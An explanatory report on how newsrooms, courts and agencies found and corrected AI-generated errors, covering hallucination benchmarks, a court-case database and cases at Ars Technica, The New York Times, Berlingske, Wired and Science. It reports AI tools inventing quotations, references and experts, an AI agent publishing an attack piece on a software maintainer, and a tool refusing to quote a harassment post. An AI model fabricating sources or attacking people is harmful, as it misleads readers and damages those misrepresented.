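# How News Outlets, Courts and Government Agencies Found and Corrected Published AI Errors

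## What counts as a published AI error and where cases are recorded

A published AI error is an AI-generated falsehood that an institution released to the public or that entered a public court record. News outlets, courts and government agencies have all published such errors since 2023, the first full year ChatGPT was publicly available. In 2026, for example, The New York Times falsely attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, traces the quotation to an AI-generated summary of his views. Even if the summary was fair to his politics, the quotation was false because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words.

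### Why a language model invents sources and quotations

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly adding a word or part of a word that is likely to follow the text so far. References are easy to imitate this way because they have a rigid form, with a surname, a year, a title and a journal. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* gives an anecdote of a client whose list of 47 citations contained 31 invented ones, including a study credited to a plausible "Dr. Peterson" in a real journal. Unless the model is connected to a search tool, it can't look a study up. It usually cites a famous paper correctly because the paper appears so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the true one. It is less reliable with obscure papers, which appear less often, and an invented reference looks exactly like a real one.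 Models can invent quotations in the same way. After training on enough of a politician's speeches, a model can produce a sentence in that politician's style whether or not the politician ever said it.

False content that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, adds that the authoritative style of such output may lead people to trust it or read it superficially, which matters when the reader is an editor or a judge.

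The way developers test models may make errors more common. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, take up an argument from Kalai and colleagues that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better choice. If a wrong answer loses a full point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing is the better choice only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

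Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, built their benchmark around that penalty. It had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, law and health among them. The model gets no documents and no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

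$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and at 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. When Astra failed to get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined, so the figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

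Other models decline far more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, shows that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and Gemini 4 Carbon did so on 11%. The page also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combined with the 11% figure, Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy on the page, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, more than four times Carbon's share. Knowing a lot and declining when one doesn't know look like separate abilities, so an office that picks a model for its knowledge won't necessarily get one that declines when it should.

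Rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed the questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not comparable with November's 59%. None of these figures applies directly to a newsroom or a law firm, because the questions are deliberately hard and many products now search before they answer. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that academic tools which first retrieve papers from an index have largely stopped inventing references. Tay argues that general web search is less safe because the web already contains invented references.

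### Four kinds of error, and one thing that is not an error

A fabricated citation refers to a case, study or document that does not exist, which makes it different from a mistake in citing a real source. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* tells readers to expect misspelled names and mistyped numbers in legal writing, but to suspect AI when they can find no information about the case at all. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, made the same distinction to Nature, saying that inaccurate citations were already plentiful before generative AI, but made-up ones are "a whole different problem". Tay points out that nonexistent references circulated in scholarship before language models did, so a missing source does not prove that a machine invented it.

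Not every appearance of a fabricated citation is a new error. A judge who exposes an invented case normally has to name it, so the name appears in a genuine ruling, where later searches can find it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis has begun adding a notice to such rulings, warning of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

A false quotation is a direct quotation that the named person never said or the named document does not contain. The speaker may be real, like Poilievre, or invented. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that The New York Times found several invented or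 misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. In law, false quotations may be replacing citations of nonexistent cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot because the cited case exists, and someone has to read it to find the error.

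Wrong facts and wrong calculations are even harder to attribute to AI. In these cases, the source exists but the claim about it is false, or a number is wrong. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations famous, also included errors of this kind. The standard database of such cases lists seven real authorities that the brief misrepresented, along with ten fabricated authorities and a false quotation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also includes arguments that "quietly hurt the client". People make all of these mistakes without AI, so a wrong figure alone is weak evidence of where it came from. To attribute one to AI, an investigator needs an admission, a record of the chatbot session or some other trace.

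Cases with invented authors fit the definition least well. Tobitt describes a column in the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, that turned out to be written by AI and credited to an author who did not exist. A person, not the model, presumably chose the false name, so this is closer to fraud than to hallucination. It still belongs with the other cases because the outlet published a falsehood that AI made easy to produce and that its own checks should have caught.

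Undisclosed AI use in an accurate text is a breach of disclosure, not an error. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against Crikey's policy, and the Sydney Morning Herald pulled a piece by an academic who acknowledged that AI had helped her write it. Tobitt mentions no false statement in either case. Readers may still reasonably feel deceived, and an editor may reasonably act on it. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a text was written by AI, are relevant only to disclosure because they do not test whether the text is true.

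### From publication to correction

A published AI error can pass through five stages: publication, first suspicion, confirmation, the institution's response and public correction. Many errors never get past publication. Suspicion can start with something unrelated to the text, as it did at the Mississippi Free Press, where the name on an invoice did not match the author's.

Confirming whether AI output is accurate requires a source outside the model: a case-law database for a court case, or a recording or the speaker for a quotation. When the cases cited by the lawyers in *Mata* were challenged, the lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

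An institution may also respond to an error without correcting it, for example by dismissing the writer or fining the lawyer but leaving the false text in place. Or it may replace the text without telling readers, which is a silent edit. A full correction changes the text and includes a notice of what was wrong. Detection lag is the time from publication to the first known identification of the error, and correction lag is the time from publication to its public correction or removal. Detection lag is based on what people wrote down, so it doesn't account for readers who noticed an error earlier and told nobody.

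### Three records of cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, the fullest record, covers courts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, started it in April 2025 after finding little data on how often hallucinations reached legal proceedings. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal concluded, expressly or by implication, that one side had relied on hallucinated material, and leaves out those that only mention AI in passing. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, but Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings.

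The early entries show how broadly the rule applies. In one from Western Australia, the judges said only that the litigant had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. One from Manchester rests on a report in the legal press, with no formal decision that Charlotin could identify. A Brazilian entry concerns a lawyer who gave an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT, which is not a fake citation. Even in recent entries, the link to AI is often an inference. Vaquill, a legal-data company that downloaded the database in October 2026, found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Warnings and orders to explain also count, so an entry need not record a punishment.

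Charlotin's page showed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it showed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November. The English barrister Matthew Lee uses a looser rule in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which counts suspected as well as confirmed cases and reached 100 for the United Kingdom in late October.

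The nearest equivalent for journalism is Tobitt's page at Press Gazette, a British trade publication, which she last updated in July 2026. She collects "some of the main examples" of AI use going wrong and asks readers to send in what she has missed. She includes the Crikey and Sydney Morning Herald removals, which do not count as published AI errors, but probably leaves out many small errors, such as those a local paper fixes the same afternoon. She gives no total, and a total would mean little for a selection like this.

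The third record is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on reputable international news outlets through a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An error that no news outlet reported therefore cannot enter the monitor. The monitor covers every sort of AI harm, from cyberattacks to child safety, and classes actual harm as an incident and potential harm as a hazard. Software detects and sorts the reports, so one entry can combine several cases. A January 2024 entry, the OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), has a summary labelled "AI generated" and covers fabricated citations in several court proceedings together with a warning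 about political deepfakes. Charlotin would list each of those court decisions separately.

### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

A rate needs a denominator, here the number of texts that people produced with AI, and none of the three records has one. What they contain is closer to a product of four quantities:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{AI-assisted texts} \times \text{share with an error} \times \text{share caught} \times \text{share of those recorded}$$

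If twice as many people use AI and the tools make half as many errors, the error count stays the same. AI use is certainly widespread. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt-collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026. Charlotin's total looks small against that volume, and he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". This reassuring conclusion may be right, but it depends on courts catching most of the errors they receive, and estimates of the errors they miss rely on evidence from outside the database.

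The same difficulty makes the trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is consistent with lower hallucination rates in some new models. But the fourth quarter was only a little over half finished, and decisions can take time to reach him. If the Fifth Circuit is right that errors now tend to be false quotations and misstatements of law, people may also be catching a smaller share of them, which would lower the count even if filings hadn't improved.

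The last of the four quantities affects comparisons between countries. The United States accounts for about two thirds of the October total, and Charlotin attributes his strong American coverage to how accessible court information is there. A country whose courts put few rulings online would contribute few cases even if its judges received many invented citations.

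## False quotations and facts caught by readers and the people quoted

Lists like Tobitt's include only the published AI errors that somebody noticed, and at news outlets that person is often outside the newsroom. An editor reading a draft mostly judges whether a quotation makes sense and sounds like the speaker, and a language model's imitation usually does both. To catch a false quotation, the editor has to look for the words in the original source, and an editor who trusts the reporter may see no reason to.

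The people quoted can spot a false quotation without searching, because they remember what they said, or at least know what they would never say. Readers who follow the subject closely have some of the same advantage. Anyone else can confirm a genuine quotation by finding one matching sentence, but to show that a quotation is false, they have to check everything the speaker might have said. That takes a few minutes if the article names a short blog post as its source, but an outsider can't do it at all if the source is a phone call.

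### How a paraphrase became a quotation at Ars Technica

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published false quotations from a short blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. Shambaugh had turned down a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, a language model set up to take actions online by itself. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the account's website. Shambaugh wrote about this on his own blog, and the story spread quickly. Nobody knew at the time whether a person was directing the agent.

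Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, had a draft from the Thursday and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's newest post. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* includes his later statement about what went wrong. On Friday 13 February, he was working from bed with Covid and a fever. He first tried to use an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to list exact passages from the post for his outline. The tool rejected the post under a content policy because Shambaugh was describing harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of the post, which went into his notes as Shambaugh's own words. He didn't check the notes against the post before using them. Kyle Orland, who shared the byline, trusted him to get the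 quotations right.

By Edwards's account, the chatbot had the real text in the chat, unlike a model that invents a study it can't look up. It is reasonable for a chatbot to paraphrase, and this paraphrase became false only when it was put in quotation marks. Only the chat log could confirm the account, but the lines Ars published do read like a summary of Shambaugh's worries.

In one of the quotations, Shambaugh supposedly wrote that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* identified another, about the blurring of "human intent and machine output", that did not appear in his blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh replied that he hadn't written the quotations and that they "never existed". He added that Ars had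 not contacted him before publishing, and he asked the site for a correction and an explanation.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents from collecting its text, so he guessed that ChatGPT or a similar tool had failed to open the page and had made up plausible quotations instead. That was wrong if Edwards's account is right, because Edwards pasted the text in himself. But Shambaugh could be certain that the words weren't his without knowing how they got there. An outsider had to rule out at least one innocent explanation, that Ars had quoted an earlier version of the text that Shambaugh later edited. A commenter under Shambaugh's post considered this and concluded that it hadn't happened.

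Aftermath reported that Ars readers also noticed the problem. They could check it because the article linked to the post. It isn't clear whether they or Shambaugh noticed it first.

Accounts also differ on when the article came down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to Sunday 15 February, two days after publication, when a note from the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, replaced the article. 404 Media reported that Ars pulled it on Friday, and that on Sunday the link led to an error page until the note went up after 1pm. Friday is almost certainly right, and TheWrap seems to have treated the removal and the note explaining it as one event. The commenter who had wondered about an edited post also copied out a message from a long-time Ars staff member, saying that the site had pulled the story and, as it was Friday afternoon, would probably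 have nothing to report until Monday. Edwards wrote that he had asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too ill to fix it that day. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also dates a first retraction notice to Friday.

In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), Fisher retracted the article and confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. He wrote that a review of recent work had found no further problems, and he apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Edwards posted his own statement on Bluesky the same day, saying management had told him to wait until the site had commented. He took full responsibility and said Orland was not at fault.

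Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site's creative director closed the readers' comment thread on 27 February, announcing that the review was complete and that Ars had taken "the appropriate internal steps". By the next day, Edwards's staff page described him in the past tense, and Dupré confirmed that Ars had dismissed him. The site later barred its reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source. The ban covers what Edwards had first tried to do with the Claude-based tool.

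### The words Pierre Poilievre did not say

The New York Times's false quotation from Pierre Poilievre took more work to expose, because the article attributed it to a speech without identifying which one. On 14 April 2026 the paper published an article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, securing a majority government. Some members of parliament had left Poilievre's Conservatives to join Carney's Liberals. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, quoted Poilievre as denouncing them in a speech in March.

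The next day, a reader named Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on Bluesky to ask where the quotation came from. According to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the words in any of them. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. In a note, it acknowledged that the quotation came from an AI-generated summary and said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

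The false version began "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left" and demanded that they resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. In the corrected article, the Times quoted a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he said that, in his personal opinion, when members break their word and switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". Both versions are hostile to the defectors, which is presumably why the false one looked right. But it would have misled readers into thinking that Poilievre had used the speech to call for immediate resignations, when he had proposed giving voters a way to remove the defectors.

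The Times also said that Poilievre had not called the defectors turncoats in the April speech, according to a passage of the correction that the software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog. That leaves open whether he used the word on another occasion.

Iris needed only public information to find this. The article named the speaker, the month and the kind of occasion, so an editor at the Times could have run the same search before publication. An invented quotation with a vaguer attribution, such as "has often said", would have been much harder to disprove.

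It is less certain that the reader's question prompted the correction. The Walrus writes only that Iris "appears" to have flagged the error, and the Times wrote that it had "learned" of the error, without saying from whom. A reply under a reporter's social media post is easy to overlook and doesn't go to the people who handle corrections. The correction came 16 days after the question, perhaps because the paper was slow to act or because nobody who could act saw the question until much later. By then the false version had also appeared in print, on page A7, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes.

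### A novelist, a reader of two reviews and a rival reporter

The Dutch novelist Heerma van Voss recognised false facts about his own book in the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar. In *When Artificial Intelligence Tells Lies* (2025), he describes hearing from a friend that the magazine had put his novel *Het Archief* ("The Archive") among the five best Dutch books of 2024. The magazine summarised it as the story of a young man who finds an archive of documents after his father's death. In the novel, the father is alive throughout and there is no such archive.

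Heerma van Voss then read the other entries and found worse errors. *De Bolle Gogh* ("The Chubby Gogh"), a biography of the film director Theo van Gogh, was described as the story of a slightly overweight young painter called Joris. *Opstand* ("Rebellion"), a work of journalism about the rise of the far right, was described as a novel about a young woman living under an oppressive regime. Each summary looks like a guess from the title. An editor who hadn't read the books would have found nothing odd in the summaries, but the back covers would have revealed the errors.

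He had no direct proof that AI was involved, so he asked ChatGPT what his book and two of the others were about. The answers were almost identical to the magazine's text. This is good evidence, but AI use remains an inference that the magazine never confirmed. Its digital managing editor blamed the errors on careless research and told him that "mistakes are also made in human work". The page had disappeared before anyone answered his first email. A week later the editor sent him the same top five with coherent summaries and no mention of the earlier version. The public knows about this silent edit mainly because the person who complained was a writer with somewhere to publish.

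Another case at The New York Times involved a January 2026 review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by the freelance critic Alex Preston. A reader told the paper that it resembled Christobel Kent's earlier review of the book in the Guardian. *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* (Kavanagh, 2026) reports that the overlap included phrases and full paragraphs. Preston told the Times that an AI tool had added material from the Guardian to his draft and that he had failed to notice and remove it. The paper added an editors' note on 30 March and, according to Tobitt, stopped working with him.

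This is a borderline case of a published AI error. Kent's sentences may have been accurate about the novel, and the falsehood lay in presenting them as Preston's. Andrea could therefore have read the review without finding a mistake about his own book. Apart from Kent, only someone who had read both reviews and remembered the first well enough was likely to notice the error.

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report from the country's Economic Council on whether it costs society less to purify drinking water or to ban pesticide spraying. The article quoted three professors. A reporter at a competing newspaper, Information, tried to find them and could not trace two. The third was a real researcher, but he worked at a different university from the one given in the article and had never spoken to Berlingske. The reporter contacted Berlingske, and Aarli-Grøndalen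 (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, reports that the paper then suspended the journalist responsible.

The journalist wanted Berlingske's internal AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier article in the paper. But the earlier article never went into the tool, as Tobitt explains, and the tool made up comments instead. Berlingske removed the resulting seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

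B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints both versions of one of those two, a line from the council's report. The false version is almost word for word correct. It gives the council's judgement that purification would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban, but omits a short clause warning that both estimates behind this judgement were uncertain. The published line did not indicate the cut, so readers got a firmer conclusion than the economists had written.

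Berlingske also hired an outside consultant to audit everything the journalist had written since the start of the year. The consultant found small mistakes, unrelated to AI, in four other articles, and the journalist returned to work in June. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said the paper doesn't allow AI to write its articles and requires a journalist to work through whatever the tools produce. He said neither rule had been followed.

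### What this kind of detection needs, and what it misses

In each of these cases, the person who complained could check the original or at least establish that there wasn't one. Shambaugh's post, Poilievre's speeches and the Guardian review were all online, and Heerma van Voss had written the novel. Information's reporter could look up professors because they normally appear on university websites. Quotations from an ordinary interview are harder to check. If a reporter talks to a shopkeeper for ten minutes and an AI tool later rewrites the notes, only the reporter and the shopkeeper could know whether a quotation is accurate, and the shopkeeper may not remember his exact words a week later.

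Complaining also takes effort, and people mostly do it when they are annoyed. Heerma van Voss sent a string of emails to two people at Harper's Bazaar and was invited to check the new summary of his book, unpaid. Shambaugh had strong reasons to object, since he had spent that week writing about an AI agent that spread falsehoods about him, and thousands of people were paying attention. Even so, he described the false lines as "nice quotes". They made him sound thoughtful and were close to things he believed. A busier person might have felt flattered and done nothing. Errors that badly misrepresent someone are therefore more likely to draw a complaint than equally false quotations that improve on what the person said.

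Once an error is reported, someone at the outlet has to correct it. Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist who wrote a blog as a fellow of the publisher Mediahuis, admitted in *I am admitting my mistake* that he had known some of his quotations were wrong and had not corrected them. The Dutch newspaper NRC exposed them instead. On a blog like this, the person who receives a complaint may well be the person who made the error, and so has a reason to delay the correction.

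His work for Mediahuis also suggests how many false quotations the people quoted can miss. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that 15 of his 53 articles for the publisher contained fabricated quotations from experts. NRC made the errors public, although one would expect experts to notice false quotations and know whom to tell. Most people don't search for their names every day, and they are even less likely to see an article published in another country or language.

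Some errors misrepresent no real person who could complain, as with the two untraceable professors in Berlingske. A wrong date or an invented statistic usually concerns no one in particular, so catching it depends on a reader who knows the right figure and doesn't assume that the newspaper knows better. Small distortions of real sentences may be the hardest errors to catch. If one of the council's economists had seen the line about purification in Berlingske, he would probably have taken it for the council's own, and the distortion may have come to light only because the invented professors had already made someone suspicious.

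## Invented authors caught by identity checks

Two professors whom nobody could trace appeared in a Berlingske article, but its author was a real journalist whom the paper could question. When the author is invented too, the outlet has only an email address, and the people quoted are often private individuals, so no colleague or reader would notice that they don't exist. Editors have still caught several invented authors, mostly through evidence outside the text, such as a payment request.

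A freelance writer usually starts with a pitch, a short email proposing an article. The editor judges it largely by how well it suits the publication, but anyone can give a language model the outlet's call for stories and get back a pitch that fits. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, had asked for stories where "health and money collide". He later suspected that one pitch appealed to him because a model had reworked his own request.

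Once the editor accepts the pitch, the writer answers queries quickly and politely. Links to earlier articles make the writer seem real, although each of those outlets may have relied on the one before. The interviewees tend to be parents, gamers or small traders, whom an editor might not expect to find online.

### Margaux Blanchard

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance journalist using the name Margaux Blanchard. Wired published one in May about couples who held their weddings inside online games such as Minecraft. According to the magazine's account in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, editors noticed nothing wrong while editing the story, but Blanchard couldn't supply the details Wired's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two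 AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after examining its details and exchanging more emails with the writer. The magazine admitted that the story hadn't been properly fact-checked or read by a more senior editor, though first-time contributors' work should generally get both checks.

Wired removed the article about two weeks after publication. In its note, Wired cited editorial standards and did not mention AI or invented people, so other editors had no warning and Blanchard kept pitching.

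In early August, Blanchard sent a pitch to Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long reported articles. Blanchard proposed visiting Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Tobitt (2025) recounts in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He searched for Gravemont, found nothing and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that the town "doesn't advertise itself" and claimed to have pieced the story together from public records requests and conversations with former trainees. When Furedi asked to see the records requests, Blanchard ignored the request and proposed a fee of $670. The town does not exist, and Furedi took the matter to Press Gazette.

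Tobitt then looked for the people in Blanchard's published work. The Wired article quoted Jessica Hu, a Chicago wedding officiant supposedly known for ceremonies on streaming and gaming platforms. An article for SFGate, a Californian news site, quoted Kayla Reed, a Disneyland enthusiast with more than 100,000 followers. Tobitt found no such officiant, and the first search result for Reed was a woman with 230 followers. Someone with 100,000 followers should be easy to find online, so failing to find her is stronger evidence of invention than failing to find a shopkeeper.

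Business Insider published two first-person essays by Blanchard in April. It took them down on 19 August, two and a half hours after Press Gazette asked about them, and removed 38 essays in all after a wider review. Cone Magazine also acted within hours. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, began taking down Blanchard's piece on journalists in Guatemala. Naked Politics, a site for young people, and SFGate followed after Tobitt's story was published.

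Several editors had turned Blanchard down without telling anyone. One asked for more detail and found the answers vague. He declined the pitch and gave a hypothetical example of what the magazine wanted, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview the subject of that example. Another editor asked for previous work and received two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. That editor said he might have believed the pitch if he had already seen Blanchard's byline in well-known publications, so Blanchard's first published articles probably made later ones easier to place.

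Gravemont is certainly fictional, and Business Insider told its staff that the contributor had misrepresented their identity. The evidence strongly suggests that a language model wrote the articles, but nobody has produced a chat log, and Blanchard answered none of Press Gazette's questions. An X account in Blanchard's name denied wrongdoing, but Press Gazette reported that the person behind it later gave the name Andrew Frelon, so the denial doesn't settle how the articles were written.

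### Following up an invoice, a quotation and a pitch

Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor at the Mississippi Free Press, published a column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. An invoice in another name later made him doubt the author, but not the column. In the explanation that Tobitt reproduces, Edwards wrote that he then tried the social media links in the writer's email signature and found them all dead or nonexistent. He searched for the name together with a company on the writer's résumé and found an editor who had dealt with the same person and discovered the deception before publishing. Edwards also concluded that AI had generated the author's photograph, and he pulled three more columns he had planned to run.

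Asking for bank details exposes false authors because a bank account in the right name is harder to invent than a biography. But outlets often ask for these details only when an article is finished or already published, and a fraudster with suitable papers would pass the check. Editors could have caught the columnist before publication by spending a few minutes checking the links and the résumé.

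At The Local, Hune-Brown checked a writer's claims before publication, but only after he and his colleagues had agreed to commission her story. In autumn 2025 a writer using the name Victoria Goldiee pitched him an article on "membership medicine", private health plans that patients pay for by subscription. She said she had written for three Canadian publications and had already interviewed several people. Hune-Brown found it odd that a freelancer had done so much reporting with no guarantee of pay. He couldn't find any of her Canadian articles, and Danielle Martin, a doctor quoted in the pitch, had never heard of Goldiee.

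He then contacted people quoted in her published articles. A climate story at Outrider, a non-profit publication, quoted Juliet Pinto as a professor of psychology. Pinto is a professor of communications, and she had not spoken to any reporter about the research. The design magazine Dwell had quoted ten prominent designers and architects, and three said, directly or through a representative, that they had not talked to Goldiee. Elaine Sutherland, a retired law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, didn't recall meeting or speaking to her.

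Sutherland said her quotation was "the sort of thing I might say", and the Journal's editor, Joshua King, said that was why the quotations raised no red flags with him. Supposed speakers couldn't always say for certain whether they had been interviewed. Sally Augustin, another person quoted in the Dwell article, didn't remember an interview and found no emails from Goldiee, but couldn't be completely sure there hadn't been one. She was content to leave the words in print.

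Goldiee agreed to a video call, then switched it to voice shortly beforehand. She told Hune-Brown that a personal assistant had spoken to Martin. When he said that the Scottish professor denied talking to her, she hung up. The call was revealing because he had done the checking first. Without it, the call would have shown only that somebody could answer a phone. Outrider, Dwell, the Journal and the Guardian then removed her articles. The Guardian piece was a personal essay about music in England with no quotations, so there was no interviewee to ask.

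Goldiee may well be a real person. A publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor Nico Santos, and a rather clumsy essay under her name dates from six months before ChatGPT's release. Hune-Brown believes she comes from Nigeria or still lives there. Whoever she is, the interviewees' denials are good evidence that at least three articles contain false quotations. Hune-Brown infers that a model produced them from the style and the slightly wrong job titles.

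Undark, a digital science magazine, pressed a would-be contributor for a video meeting before commissioning anything. Its editor, Tom Zeller Jr., describes the exchange in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*. The writer had proposed a study of a 1966 programme that drafted men with low test scores into the Vietnam War, and Undark could find no publishing record for her. She eventually agreed to a voice call. The editors spoke to a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and who did not know the material in her pitch. She was a real person and had placed articles elsewhere, so a passport check would have cleared her.

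In June 2025, editors at the Toronto magazine The Grind discovered that a writer who had described the interiors of two local restaurants and quoted people there was based outside Canada. When questioned, the writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors came to suspect AI in seven other commissioned articles and postponed the issue. Some of those writers supplied fake phone numbers for their sources, which the editors could check.

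### A real journalist's name at Science

On 19 June 2026, the news section of the journal Science published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain's processing of information. The byline was Caroline Williams, a British science journalist, but she had not written it. The impostor didn't need to invent a career, because an editor who looked up Williams's earlier work would have found plenty of genuine articles on closely related subjects.

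The impostor also pitched to Nature, on 24 August. Cutts (2026) reports in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* that the pitch was plausible but rambling, named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, still needed several rounds of emails to realise something was wrong. One of them, Brendan Maher, alerted Williams, and editors at other magazines told her about suspicious messages. She posted screenshots on LinkedIn with a warning to editors. An editor at Science saw her posts in mid-September, and on 16 September, 89 days after publication, Science replaced the article with a statement about the impersonation.

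John Travis, who manages the journal's news section, told Zeller that his team and the scientists in the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. "We were conned," he said. The team would probably have discovered the fraud in June if it had contacted Williams through her own website or publisher instead of replying to the address on the pitch.

Nobody had identified a specific factual error in the article, and Zeller calls it accurate. Cutts reports that two of its quotations came from other writers' published stories. The impostor had also emailed scientists in Williams's name asking for comments, so some of the quotations may be the scientists' own words, given to someone they thought was a journalist they knew. Science's readers were misled about who had done the reporting, but perhaps not about the research itself.

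The evidence for AI use comes from Pangram, an AI-text detector. Based on its analysis of the pitch and first draft, Travis's team believed the impostor had relied heavily on AI. Cutts ran one of the impostor's emails through Pangram, which rated it entirely AI-generated, but she still wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of AI use. Williams could say with certainty that she hadn't written the article, so the impersonation is clear whether or not the impostor used AI.

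### What OpenAI could see

AI companies can see how customers use their models to produce articles, which editors cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iran-linked campaign that the company named "Bogus Bylines". Its operators had placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, under seven invented names. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, dates the first known article to July 2025 and describes the method. The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and an outlet's submission guidelines, and asked how well the draft met them. They approved its revisions, then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", one of the invented names.

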